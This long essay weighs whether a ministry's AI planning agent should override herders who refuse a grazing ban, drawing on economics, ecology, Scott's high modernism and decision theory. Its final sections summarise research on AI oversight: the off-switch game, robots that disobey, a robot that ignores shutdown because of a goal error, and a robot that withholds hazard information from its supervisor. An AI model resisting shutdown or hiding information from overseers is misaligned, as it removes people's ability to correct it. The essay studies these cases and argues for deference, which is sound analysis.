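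In a larger example, Finland ceded a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union after the Second World War and resettled the 430,000 people who lived there, mostly Karelians. In *The Long-Term Effects of Forced Migration*, Sarvimäki, Uusitalo and Jäntti (2010) found that 25 years later the displaced earned substantially more than similar people who had not had to move, though only men from rural areas gained. An earlier version of the paper found no effect on women's incomes. The men gained mainly because they moved sooner from farming to modern jobs and from the countryside to towns. In later work quoted on a World Bank blog, the same economists estimated that farmers could raise their long-term income by 70–80% by leaving agriculture. They suspect that habit keeps many farmers from leaving.

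So some people stay in places and jobs that pay them much less than they could earn elsewhere, and the herders might be among them. But the Icelanders' and Finns' experiences were quite different from the grazing ban. Iceland paid owners the replacement value of their houses and let them settle wherever they liked, and most of those who had lost a house chose to go back. The fishing industry was working normally again by 1974. Finland gave displaced farmers new land in areas with similar soil and climate, and settled former neighbours near each other. People in both countries were displaced but could continue their old work, and those who took up better-paid work did so by choice.

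The Icelandic figure also covers only people who left because of the eruption and would otherwise have stayed. It excludes the majority who returned, who may have had the most to lose by leaving. A ban would apply to both groups. Suppose 600 of the herders would gain $3,000 a year in town and the other 1,400 would lose $1,000. The average herder would gain $200, and the ministry could truthfully report that moving raises incomes. An open offer of flats and training would let the 600 gain their $3,000 while the other 1,400 lost nothing.

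### What income leaves out

Income is a particularly poor guide when people move from land to a town. A herding family drinks its own milk, eats its own meat and pays no rent. Surveyors who count only cash will underestimate how well the family lives on the pasture. Even if they value the milk correctly, a higher wage in town may mostly pay for things the family used to get for free, as the extra earnings in Addis Ababa mostly paid for housing and transport.

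Higher earnings can also come from longer hours. In Addis Ababa, employed men who had been evicted worked about 49 hours a week, four more than those who had stayed. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the men would otherwise have done with that time.

Income figures also leave out some benefits of moving. Icelanders who moved because of the eruption were less likely to die before 50 or to need a disability pension, and more likely to marry. A herder with a difficult pregnancy is much safer near a hospital. But tax records don't measure the value of being good at one's work, or of living where one's parents are buried. People value such things very differently, so the person concerned is usually the best source on how much they matter.

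### Preferences that adjust to bad options

The ministry could answer that the herders are a poor source because they have never known anything better. This is an argument for paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Unlike the argument about floods, it would apply even if nobody lived downstream.

The argument relies on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to bad or narrow options. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, the fox's desire changes without the fox noticing, to relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach, whereas a monk might deliberately learn to want less. The fox's contentment is not evidence that the grapes would have been bad.

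Amartya Sen, who was concerned with measuring welfare, argued that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction can hide how little they have. His best-known example is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows in Bengal were generally among the most deprived people. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000), using the example of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for years. Men there could move on to better-paid work and women could not, but Jayamma accepted this as the way things were and did not complain. Nussbaum therefore judges people's situations against a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be,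 such as living in good health and having control over their surroundings. The list is meant to secure real options, which people may decline, as when someone with plenty of food chooses to fast.

These arguments show that contentment is weak evidence of wellbeing, but letting officials use them is risky. Almost any preference has adapted to circumstances, including a city planner's preference for city life, so a ministry that can discount a refusal by calling it adaptive could discount any refusal.

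Serene Khader addresses this danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). For Khader, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person thought it over under better conditions. Someone with such a preference may still be capable of choosing, and people who accept one bad thing are often making a sensible trade. A mother who eats last may know that she needs more food but have decided that keeping the peace with her husband's family matters more. An income of her own might help her, whereas information about nutrition would not.

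Khader concludes that outsiders should treat a suspicious preference as a reason to investigate. They should start by assuming that people generally try to live well, ask what the choice achieves for the person who makes it, and then work with that person to improve the options. This takes longer than overruling people or accepting whatever they say. It also requires outsiders to have a defensible idea of basic flourishing, and some critics of development work would deny that they have one. Khader responds by keeping that idea modest and working it out across cultures, so that it covers things like health and safety and leaves most ways of life open.

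### Are the herders mistaken?

On Khader's first condition, most of the herders' refusals do not look adaptive. A life of skilled work among relatives, with enough to eat, is compatible with basic flourishing even on $2,000 a year. Elster's fable of the fox who disdains grapes he cannot reach also fits the herders badly, because the ministry is offering them what they refuse. Elster pointed out that necessity cannot explain why people want something if they are also free not to have it. The offer of a flat probably comes too late to give a herder of 50 that kind of freedom, but a herder of 20 can seriously consider it.

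The idea of adaptive preferences may apply better to some people who agree to move than to those who refuse. If the ministry let the wells decay, a herder who now says that the pasture is finished and the town will do may have adjusted to neglect. The Tibetan households that felt obliged to agree to relocation had adjusted to pressure. A ministry that looks for adaptation only among those who refuse is using the idea to get the answer it wants.

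Some refusals would still deserve a closer look. Suppose a woman says that she does not need a clinic, and the nearest one is two days away. Khader's approach would have the ministry ask her why. She might distrust the staff, be unable to leave the animals, or never have met anyone whom a clinic had helped. Each reason suggests a different remedy, such as a nurse who speaks her language or a clinic that travels with the herds, and none of these remedies requires closing the pasture. The ministry could also offer any family a winter in town while keeping its grazing permit open, so that families who came back in spring would know what they were refusing.

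Children are the hardest part, since parents who refuse are deciding for them as well. In Iceland, a parent's refusal could have kept a child from a much better career. States already overrule parents for children's sake, for instance by making school compulsory. But the displaced children of Santiago did worse, so the ministry cannot assume that a move would help. It could build a school on the pasture and pay for teenagers to train in town if they want to. That would give them most of what the young Icelanders gained, and their parents could keep their work.

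Suppose the ministry can show that a herder would earn $3,000 a year in town, and the herder, after spending a winter there, believes the figure but still refuses to move. The herder may have been wrong about wages before that winter, but that doesn't make it a mistake to prefer the pasture, because it may be reasonable to give up $1,000 a year for a life that suits one better. People with safe jobs and large houses often turn down better-paid work in other cities, and nobody forces them to move.

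Even if the herder is mistaken, that alone doesn't give anyone else the right to correct the mistake by force. Doctors are often right about the operations their patients refuse, and they may try to persuade them, but they may not operate without consent. Similarly, the ministry's evidence about wages gives it a good reason to make the offer and keep it open. If anything justifies closing the pasture against the herders' will, it must be the benefit to the people downstream.

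## High modernism and local knowledge

The benefit to the people downstream is still a forecast. The ministry's agent predicts that closing the upper pastures will let the grass recover, and that thicker grass will mean fewer floods and less dust. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott tried to explain why governments have so often trusted forecasts like this one and been wrong.

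In Scott's account, a government cannot tax or help people it knows nothing about, so it replaces local customs with maps, registers, surnames and standard measures. Scott calls this making a place "legible". The records leave out most of what happens there, which does little harm until somebody treats them as complete. Officials are prone to that mistake if they believe in high modernism, Scott's name for strong confidence that experts can redesign social life from above by scientific plan. Scott thought the worst disasters happened when a state with legible subjects and high-modernist confidence also had the power to force its plans on a society too weak to resist.

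The plans ignored local practical knowledge, which Scott calls mētis, after the Greek word for cunning. People gain it by living and working in one place, and it is hard to write down or transfer elsewhere. A herder may know which slope loses its snow first, or when a spring is about to fail, without being able to explain how.

### Spruce in rows

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield each year. Scott describes how assistants walked through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the matching colour into every trunk. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Foresters later made the counting easier by planting Norway spruce of the same age in rows and clearing the underbrush.

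Forest owners made good money from this for about a century, as the economist Brad DeLong recounts in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of Scott's book. But without underbrush and rotting wood, the forest had fewer insects, birds and mammals, and the soil got back fewer nutrients. Trees of one age and species also blew down together in storms and passed pests to each other. Scott quotes an estimate by the forester Richard Plochmann that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20% to 30%. Spruce often stands for 80 years or more before felling, so the people who planted the first rows did not live to see the problem.

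A fall of 20% to 30% is a serious loss but not a collapse, and German foresters kept growing spruce profitably. The forests' fragility may be a greater problem. Thonfeld and colleagues (2022) used satellite images to estimate that Germany lost about 501,000 hectares of tree cover between January 2018 and April 2021, nearly 5% of its forest. Drought and bark beetles caused most of the damage, and spruce was the worst affected.

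### Tanzania's villages

Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, wanted farmers who lived in scattered homesteads to move into villages, where the government could give them schools, clinics and clean water. He first relied mainly on persuasion. By 1973 only about two million people, roughly 15% of the population, lived in the new villages. The government then began forcing people to move on a large scale, and officials in some districts burned houses so that people could not go back.

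About five million people moved between 1973 and 1976, according to DeLong. By the end of 1976, more than 80% of rural Tanzanians lived in registered villages, as Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues report in *State Building in a Diverse Society* (2024). Not all of them had moved, because farmers in some regions already lived in large villages.

Most people who moved went less than eight kilometres, but a farmer with fields eight kilometres away would have to walk about four hours a day and could not guard the crops at night. Officials put many villages beside roads, on land that did not suit the crops people knew how to grow. Herders had to bring their cattle to one place, where disease spread and the animals damaged the range. Tanzania imported large amounts of grain in the mid-1970s, although drought was partly to blame. Scott thought a stronger state would have done more harm. People limited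 the harm by running away, smuggling, trading unofficially and stalling.

In *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes* (2005), the anthropologist Tania Li follows another anthropologist, James Ferguson, in arguing that we should ask what such schemes do as well as why they fail. Carlitz and colleagues studied what villagization did by comparing people who were of primary-school age during the policy with people who were slightly too old or too young, across districts where more or fewer people lived in registered villages. Children in the new villages had studied a curriculum that stressed the nation over the tribe. About two decades after the policy ended, those from more heavily villagized districts identified more strongly as Tanzanians, and the men among them were more likely to marry women from other ethnic groups. This group also respected state authority more, was more willing to accept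 one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability.

An earlier doctoral thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, who co-wrote the paper, found that villagized areas had more schooling and better public services but lower consumption. So villagization probably made people poorer, but it succeeded in building a state. The results also suggest that a government should not treat later approval as proof that it was right to move people, because if it also runs the schools, it may have taught their children to approve.

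Li also complains that Scott pays too much attention to the state, since charities, scientists and social reformers also try to improve people's lives according to their own plans. Ferguson's main example was a livestock project in Lesotho, partly funded by Canada, that fenced off a block of common range for a few selected owners. Other herders cut the fence. In the pasture case, the high-modernist confidence could come from the lender and the company that developed the AI model, even if the ministry was modest about its own expertise.

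### Hayek's point and a list of successes

DeLong admires Scott's book but complains that economists had made its central argument decades earlier. Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that a planner could never collect all the knowledge an economy needs. That knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it concerns circumstances that change from day to day. Scott mentions Hayek a few times but largely ignores this debt.

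The omission matters because Hayek had a remedy. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without anyone having to write it down. If the people downstream offered to rent the upper pastures, the rent each herder demanded would reflect things about the grass, the animals and the family that no survey had recorded. Scott distrusted markets too, because they also reduce a place to a few standard categories, and a rent would reflect little of what the herders want to pass on to their children. Still, Hayek's approach gives the ministry a way to use local knowledge that it cannot understand. Scott offers less help with what to do instead, a weakness the political scientist Henry Farrell points out in *High Modernism made our world*, an otherwise admiring essay in Programmable Mutter.

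A more damaging objection is that Scott chose failures. DeLong notes that Scott could have written about English farming, where systematic experiments with crop rotation and fertiliser succeeded. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2017), adds the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice from the 1960s. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimated that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010. Sewers and smallpox eradication are also examples of success.

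In many of these successes, people could test the plan before relying on it. A farmer could sow the new wheat in one corner of a field and go back to the old seed if it failed. Alexander suspects that gradual change explains much of the difference between Western farming and Tanzania's villages, but gives Japan as a counterexample. Within about five years of taking power in 1868, its new government abolished the feudal domains, made schooling compulsory and imposed a new land tax. Peasants rioted, but Japan industrialised quickly.

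Alexander asks when to trust local knowledge over expert advice. He writes that psychiatric patients often know very well how they react to a drug, even when the reaction is the opposite of what doctors expect. But he also compares the familiar story of wise farmers with that of people who refuse vaccines because they fear autism, and finds it unclear which story fits a new case. One plausible answer is that local knowledge is best where people act often and soon see the results. Herders find out each spring whether they grazed a slope too hard last year, but they get no such feedback about a flood 200 kilometres downstream. The ministry should therefore trust the herders' judgment over its own on how the pasture responds to animals, but not necessarily on what the river does.

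### How many animals can a pasture carry?

The standard argument for restricting grazing relies on carrying capacity, the number of animals a pasture can feed year after year without damage. To estimate it, an official measures how much grass grows, decides how much to leave uneaten, and divides the rest by what one animal eats. Suppose a hectare produces 1,000 kilograms of dry grass in an average year, half should be left uneaten, and a sheep eats 650 kilograms a year. The hectare can then carry 500/650, or about 0.77, sheep.

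This number is useful if rainfall is steady. But suppose the same hectare produces 1,500 kilograms in wet years and 500 in dry ones. It can carry 1.15 sheep in a wet year and 0.38 in a dry one. The official limit of 0.77 leaves a third of the grass unused in wet years and allows twice as many animals as the land can feed in dry ones. Herders who can move would do better to take their animals where rain has fallen.

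In 1988, the ecologists James Ellis and David Swift argued that development projects in dry parts of Africa were wrong to rely on carrying capacity. In Turkana, in northern Kenya, droughts killed animals so often that herds rarely grew large enough to do lasting damage to the plants. Rainfall affected the grass more than grazing did. This view became known as non-equilibrium rangeland ecology, because plants and animals in such places never settle into a balance.

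Andrew Illius and Tim O'Connor replied in 1999 that the balance still exists, but in a smaller area. The number of animals that survive a dry season depends on a few places that stay green, such as riverbanks and swamps, and those places can suffer from overgrazing. If a government brings in hay to keep herds alive through a drought, it removes that limit and may put the wider range at risk too.

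The two sides are partly describing different places. A common rule of thumb is that non-equilibrium ecology applies where annual rainfall typically varies by more than about 33% around its average. Von Wehrden and colleagues (2012) tested this against studies from around the world and found that grazing damage was mostly limited to places with steadier rain or a reliable source of water or fodder. Rainfall on the eastern Tibetan Plateau is fairly steady, so limits on livestock make more sense there than in the deserts of western Inner Mongolia.

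### What grazing bans have done

China offers the largest test of grazing bans. From 2003, the government fenced degraded grassland on the Tibetan Plateau, in Inner Mongolia and elsewhere. From 2011, it also paid herders 6 yuan a year per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare) under a ban. A household that stopped grazing 100 hectares received 9,000 yuan a year, about $1,400 at the time.

The government partly justified the policy by saying that grazing had badly degraded the plateau. Richard Harris reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that degradation was a real problem, but that nobody had reliably measured its extent and its causes were uncertain. Besides livestock, researchers have blamed a warmer climate, burrowing pikas and the policy of settling herders on fenced plots.

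Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering the efficiency of grazing exclusion using fences on the Tibetan Plateau*, combined the results of many fencing studies and surveyed herders. Plants grew better inside the fences for up to four years in degraded alpine meadows and up to eight years in the drier alpine steppe. After that, fencing brought no further ecological or economic benefit. It also blocked the movement of wild animals, increased grazing pressure outside the fences and left herders less satisfied. Sun and colleagues recommend short closures for badly degraded land and traditional free grazing where possible.

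Recovery can last longer elsewhere. Hu and colleagues (2016) combined results from 51 fenced sites across China's grasslands, including Inner Mongolia. Plant growth and soil carbon increased at most of them and levelled off after about 15 years. So a ministry that mainly wants to store carbon has a better case for a long ban than one that wants more grass. That case is stronger in wetter areas, where the soil gained carbon faster.

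Restricting herders' mobility may itself damage grassland. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Elinor Ostrom and colleagues describe how David Sneath used satellite images to compare neighbouring grasslands in Russia, China and Mongolia. About three-quarters of the pasture on the Russian side and more than a third on the Chinese side had degraded, compared with a tenth in Mongolia. Russia and China had settled their herders permanently, while Mongolia had let them keep moving over long distances. The three areas also differ in population and in how much land farmers have ploughed, so mobility may not explain the whole gap.

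Some evidence supports limits on grazing. Hou and colleagues (2021) combined satellite data with household surveys and found that China's payments for limiting grazing improved the grassland and raised herders' incomes, though they also increased inequality. On the Loess Plateau, two projects that the World Bank supported from 1994 combined grazing bans with terraces, tree planting and livestock pens. The Bank reports that plant cover rose from 17% to 34% and annual incomes from about $70 to $200 per person. Incomes were rising across rural China at the time, so the projects cannot account for all of the increase. Farmers there kept their land and animals, and got better fields in return for the pasture they gave up.

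These results suggest a cheaper plan for the upper pastures. The ministry could close a quarter of the land for five years, then the next quarter, so that every part had rested once after 20 years. If the herders' losses were proportional to the area closed, each would lose $375 a year instead of $1,500. They would need to reduce their herds by a quarter, because otherwise the open land would carry a third more animals per hectare. The people downstream might wait longer for relief from the floods, and a permanent closure might still be best on the steepest slopes.

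### Can AI see what ministries missed?

Scott wrote about officials with paper maps and a few statistics, and some of his argument depends on how little they could know. An AI agent could combine daily satellite images with weather forecasts, the movements of animals wearing GPS collars, and long interviews with all 2,000 herders in their own language. It could set a different limit for each slope and change it every week, so it would not need a single carrying capacity for the whole basin. That would remove much of what non-equilibrium ecologists disliked about the old limits.

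In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade define "high-tech modernism" as the use of machine-learning algorithms to organise social, economic and political life. They agree that machine learning discards much less information than traditional bureaucracy did. A bureaucracy might divide people into a dozen broad groups, whereas an algorithm can put each person in their own category and keep updating it. In his essay on Scott, Farrell leaves open whether machine learning can capture tacit knowledge. Language models don't work by the rigid rules that Scott criticised, but they also lack a herder's practical experience.

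An insurance scheme in northern Kenya shows some of what distant measurement misses. Since 2010, herders there have been able to buy cover that pays out when satellites show unusually little green vegetation. Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2016) compared the payouts with individual households' losses and found that insured herders still carried about 69% of their original risk. Satellites detected droughts reasonably well, but many animals died for reasons particular to one household, such as disease or predators. Satellites also cannot easily distinguish good grazing from weeds that animals won't eat, so a pasture can look greener while the grazing gets worse.

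Interviews and collars would fill some of these gaps. A model could learn from the collar data what a herder does but cannot put into words. But it would learn least about rare events. A few years of data may contain no severe winter, while an old herder may remember where the animals survived one 40 years ago. Local knowledge also goes out of date when people stop using it. Ten years after a ban, the agent would have an excellent record of how people used to herd, but fewer people could tell it what had changed.

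People also change what they do when someone measures them. Farrell and Fourcade draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who pointed out that people who know how an institution has classified them may come to fit the category or resist it. In parts of northern China, herders responded to grazing bans by grazing their animals at night. If the ministry's agent cut the quota of any herder who reported a poor spring, herders would soon report every spring as excellent.

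Better information would make the agent's plan more accurate, but it could make resistance harder. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of American banks, which once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black, and anyone could see this on a map. Credit scores replaced the map with a separate number for each person, which made it harder for people to see what they had in common or to object together. The grazing ban is like the map because it closes the same pasture to 2,000 people on the same day, which gives them an obvious reason to meet. If the agent instead gave each household its own weekly quota and slowly reduced them all, the herders could lose just as much without a shared decision to oppose.

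The herders would also have fewer ways to escape a bad plan. Tanzanians could return to their old fields because officials often did not know where they were, but a herder whose animals wear collars cannot graze them secretly at night. Stricter enforcement helps the people downstream if the plan is good, but if the plan is bad, the agent has removed a means of escape that was one of the few limits on the harm villagization did.

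AI weakens the part of Scott's argument that depends on planners' ignorance, but not the parts about coercion and weak resistance. It may make overconfidence worse, because officials will find it harder to doubt a plan based on millions of measurements than one based on a paper map.

### What planning systems optimise

Even a system with perfect information pursues only the goals somebody has given it. The land-use planner by Pelcner and colleagues is a good example because its objective is public. It divides land in Britain into parcels of one square kilometre and selects which to convert to housing. The goals of its simulated policymakers are to keep woodland and farmland, build away from bogs, mountains and heaths, and put new homes near existing towns. With equal weights on the three goals, it scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on each, about 0.05 better than the best rival method.

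The system is also described as including "bottom-up" preferences, but nobody asked any residents. A neural network represents local investors and is rewarded when land becomes more "attractive", which depends on how close it is to features such as forests, rivers and towns. The system infers society's preferences from the existing pattern of land types, assuming it reflects what people have wanted. In England, that pattern is partly the result of acts of Parliament that enclosed about a fifth of the country, mostly between 1750 and 1850, often against the wishes of people who used the commons. A model trained on that pattern would treat the enclosers' preferences as those of society as a whole.

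It measures well-being by the share of housing that is occupied. Suppose the town in the pasture case has homes for 10,000 people and 2,000 of those places are empty. Moving the herders in would raise well-being from 80% to 100%, even if every one of them hated it. Pelcner and colleagues designed the system for British housing, not for resettlement, and they list income distribution and affordability as things to add. But the example shows that a measure that is reasonable for one purpose could easily give absurd results when used for another.

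Conservation planners have used similar software for longer. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (2022), Silvestro and colleagues introduced CAPTAIN, a program that learned by trial and error in simulated landscapes which areas to protect on a limited budget. They tested it on data for 1,517 tree species in Madagascar, and it protected at least 10% of every species' range in 68% of runs. Marxan, the standard program at the time, did so in at most 2% of runs.

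CAPTAIN represents people mainly as a disturbance to nature and as a cost, and protecting an area generally costs more where people disturb it more. This makes sense for a city or a mine, but pasture with few buildings or roads can look almost empty, so the planner could select the herders' land because protecting it seems cheap. Two later systems have widened the ecological goals without giving residents a say. Equihua and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to connect habitats so that animals can move between them, and Silvestro's group has extended its approach to restoring damaged land, weighing carbon as well as species and cost.

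Adding a term for the herders' income would help, but the planner would then trade that income against grass and floods at whatever rate the ministry chose. The ministry could instead instruct the planner to consider only plans that the herders' assembly had accepted. The planner would then have to look for something like the rotating closures, and someone would have to take its proposals back to the assembly.

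Australia came part of the way towards this when it redrew the zones of the Great Barrier Reef in 2004. Planners used Marxan to find combinations of areas that would protect every type of habitat while affecting fishers and other users as little as possible. They then published a draft, received more than 31,000 submissions over two rounds of consultation, and redrew many of the boundaries by hand. The area closed to fishing rose from under 5% of the park to 33%. Fishing businesses could not veto the plan, but the government eventually paid over 200 million Australian dollars to help those affected, many times what it had first expected.

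## Refusal as evidence about the plan

The herders' refusal may be evidence that the plan is worse than the agent forecasts. Even a ministry that cares only about aggregate welfare should want that evidence, because objections can improve a plan even when the people who raise them have no right to stop it. If the herders do have a right to the pasture, the ministry also needs their consent or a strong justification for acting without it, however good the plan is.

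### Updating on a refusal

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its forecasts are right and the ban would benefit the basin by $3 million a year. It gives a 20% chance that it has missed something and the ban would cost the basin $9 million a year. For example, the herders may clear the channels that carry meltwater off the slopes, and floods would get worse without them. On average, going ahead is worth 0.8 × $3 million − 0.2 × $9 million, or $0.6 million a year.

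Suppose also that the herders refuse 30% of plans that are good for the basin and 90% of plans that are bad for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the plan is good once they have refused:

P(good | refusal) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

Going ahead now has an expected loss of about $2.1 million a year, so the agent should drop the plan or change it. The plan is still more likely to be good than bad, but the possible loss is three times the possible gain, so the ban breaks even only if it has a 75% chance of being good. Because the agent started at only 80%, even weak evidence could bring the chance below that level. If the herders refused 60% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, their refusal would lower the chance to 73%, and the ban would have an expected loss of about $0.3 million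 a year.

But if the herders refuse good and bad plans equally often, say 85% of each, their refusal is not evidence about the plan. The chance that the plan is good stays at 80%, and the ban is still worth $0.6 million a year. This may be closer to the truth in the pasture case, because the herders have good reason to refuse a ban that would take three-quarters of their income, whether or not it reduced floods.

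The ministry could learn more about why herders refuse by offering each of them $2,000 a year. That is more than the income they would lose, so lost income would no longer explain a refusal. They might still refuse because they love the work, distrust the promise or know something about the slopes. Asking them why would help separate these reasons. If a herder says that the channels will clog, for example, the agent can check. The ministry could also learn from whether herders who reject a permanent ban would accept the rotating closures.

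The calculation with Bayes' rule treats the herders' 1,700 refusals as a single piece of evidence. The agent should not count them separately, because the herders know the same slopes and talk to each other, and many probably rely on the judgment of a few experienced neighbours. If the refusals were independent and each were just 1% more likely under a bad plan than under a good one, together they would multiply the odds that the plan is bad by about 22 million.

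### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The agent's starting estimate is probably too high, because it chose the ban from many possible plans. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased overall. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high.

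The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose that all the plans have the same true value and that the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. With three plans, the winner looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and with 30 plans about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For n plans, the average is a case of the formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

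E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. For 1,000 plans, the result is about 3.2. So if the agent compared 1,000 worthless plans and its errors had a standard deviation of about $0.93 million a year, the plan it ranked highest would appear, on average, to be worth $3 million a year, which is what the ministry expects from the ban.

Real plans differ in value, which makes the problem smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations, correcting the 0.22 in their original paper. The agent's errors in estimating the value of 1,000 grazing plans would also be correlated, because it would use the same flood model for all of them. That weakens the curse, but if the flood model is wrong, every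 plan may look too good, and comparing the plans will not reveal the error.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such plans usually are. Suppose the true values of plans are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1 million, and the agent's errors have the same standard deviation. An estimate of $3 million should then be cut to $1.5 million. Less reliable estimates need larger cuts, which can change the ranking. If the errors for the ban have a standard deviation of $2 million, its $3 million estimate falls to $0.6 million. Rotating closures estimated at $2 million, with an error standard deviation of only $0.5 million, would fall to $1.6 million and rank higher. But the agent has to know how large its errors are, which is hard for a plan unlike any it has seen carried out.

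Testing the plan with the agent's own model may not help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied algorithms that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built a simulation in which no assignment method could do better than chance. The usual evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under a different assignment, still produced estimates of employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the research teams has since produced new estimates with a more reliable method. But Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal, and 53 of them relied on the flawed method.

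The more reliable method needs past decisions that involved some chance, such as officials placing refugees at random. The ministry has no such decisions to draw on, because it has one pasture and has never closed it. Searching through more plans could make the choice worse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) compares the optimizer's curse with a similar problem in AI, where a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grows, the winning score keeps rising, but the true quality of the winner peaks and then falls.

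The herders' opinion is useful here because the agent did not use it to choose the ban. They may be wrong about the plan, but their opinion doesn't depend on the errors that happened to favor the plan and put it at the top of the agent's list.

### The off-switch game

AI researchers have studied a similar problem, which is when a machine should let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. The robot's incentive to wait is:

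Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the value of the action to the human, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it. E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting for the human's decision never lowers the expected value of the outcome, and it raises that value whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan does better by waiting, because the human will stop it only in the 1% of cases where the plan is bad. The model assumes that waiting has no downside of its own.

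Suppose the herders control the switch. If they refuse 30% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, waiting for their answer and obeying it is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × $3 million − 0.2 × 0.1 × $9 million, or $1.5 million a year. Acting at once is worth $0.6 million, so Δ is $0.9 million. If they refuse 85% of both kinds, waiting is worth $0.09 million and Δ is about −$0.5 million.

An AI system's incentive to wait for a human's decision depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch. A ministry that considers herders ignorant could use the same reasoning to ignore them.

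Later work found that a robot can also lose its incentive to defer because of its own mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot with an accurate model of a person who sometimes makes mistakes can do better by occasionally disobeying. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. For example, if the agent's model leaves out the graves on the upper pastures, the agent may find no sensible reason to refuse a generous offer and treat the refusal as a mistake.

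Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error reverses part of a robot's goal. The robot ignores an instruction to shut down because it still calculates that carrying on is best. In the example, it works better to give the robot a fixed rule to stop when told, provided it can't find a way around the rule. Treating refusal only as evidence therefore has a serious weakness. An agent that calculates how much weight to give the herders' refusal may give it too little in exactly the cases where its other calculations are wrong.

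A lack of refusal can mislead too. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its supervisor can't see. The supervisor expects a small gain on average and lets the robot carry on, although the shelf is likely to collapse. Similarly, if the agent knew that the flats in town stood on unstable ground and did not tell the herders, their agreement to move would not show that the flats were safe.

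### The herders answer for themselves

The off-switch game assumes that the person at the switch is the person whose welfare the robot is trying to maximise. The herders are only 2% of the people whose welfare the ministry counts. They can be perfectly rational and well informed and still refuse a plan that is good for the basin, because it is bad for them. They might also accept a plan to double their herds that earned them $1 million a year and cost the people downstream $4 million. In both cases, the basin as a whole would be better off if the agent did the opposite of what the herders said.

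Giving the switch to the people downstream would create the same problem in reverse. The ministry could hold it, but officials have their own interests and know less about the pasture than the herders do.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. Each person wants the best result for themselves, but the robot maximises a combined measure of everyone's welfare, so people may gain by misreporting what they want. The paper uses a theorem about voting to show that, when people care mainly about what the robot will do later, any fixed rule that never rewards such strategic behaviour either limits the choice to two outcomes or lets one person decide.

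One reason to value a simple vote on a single plan is that if the only outcomes are the ban and no ban, a herder has no reason to vote for the one they like less. But if the agent adjusts each offer to the losses people report, herders have a reason to exaggerate, and so do people downstream when they describe their floods. Even a simple vote becomes part of a negotiation if everyone expects a better offer after a refusal.

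What people do can be more reliable evidence of their preferences than what they say. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found that people reveal their preferences honestly through their work if enough of their reward comes from that work rather than from what the robot does afterwards. A herder who keeps animals off a slope in a dry spring gives up grass, which is fairly good evidence that the slope needs rest. But the herder has a reason to graze the slope if the agent will use that choice to decide whether to close it for good.

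### When the agent knows more

A refusal changes the agent's confidence in the plan less when the agent is more certain to begin with. In the table, the herders still refuse 30% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, and only the agent's starting confidence varies.

| Chance that the plan is good, before asking | Yearly value of the ban before asking | Yearly value after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +$0.6 million | −$2.1 million |
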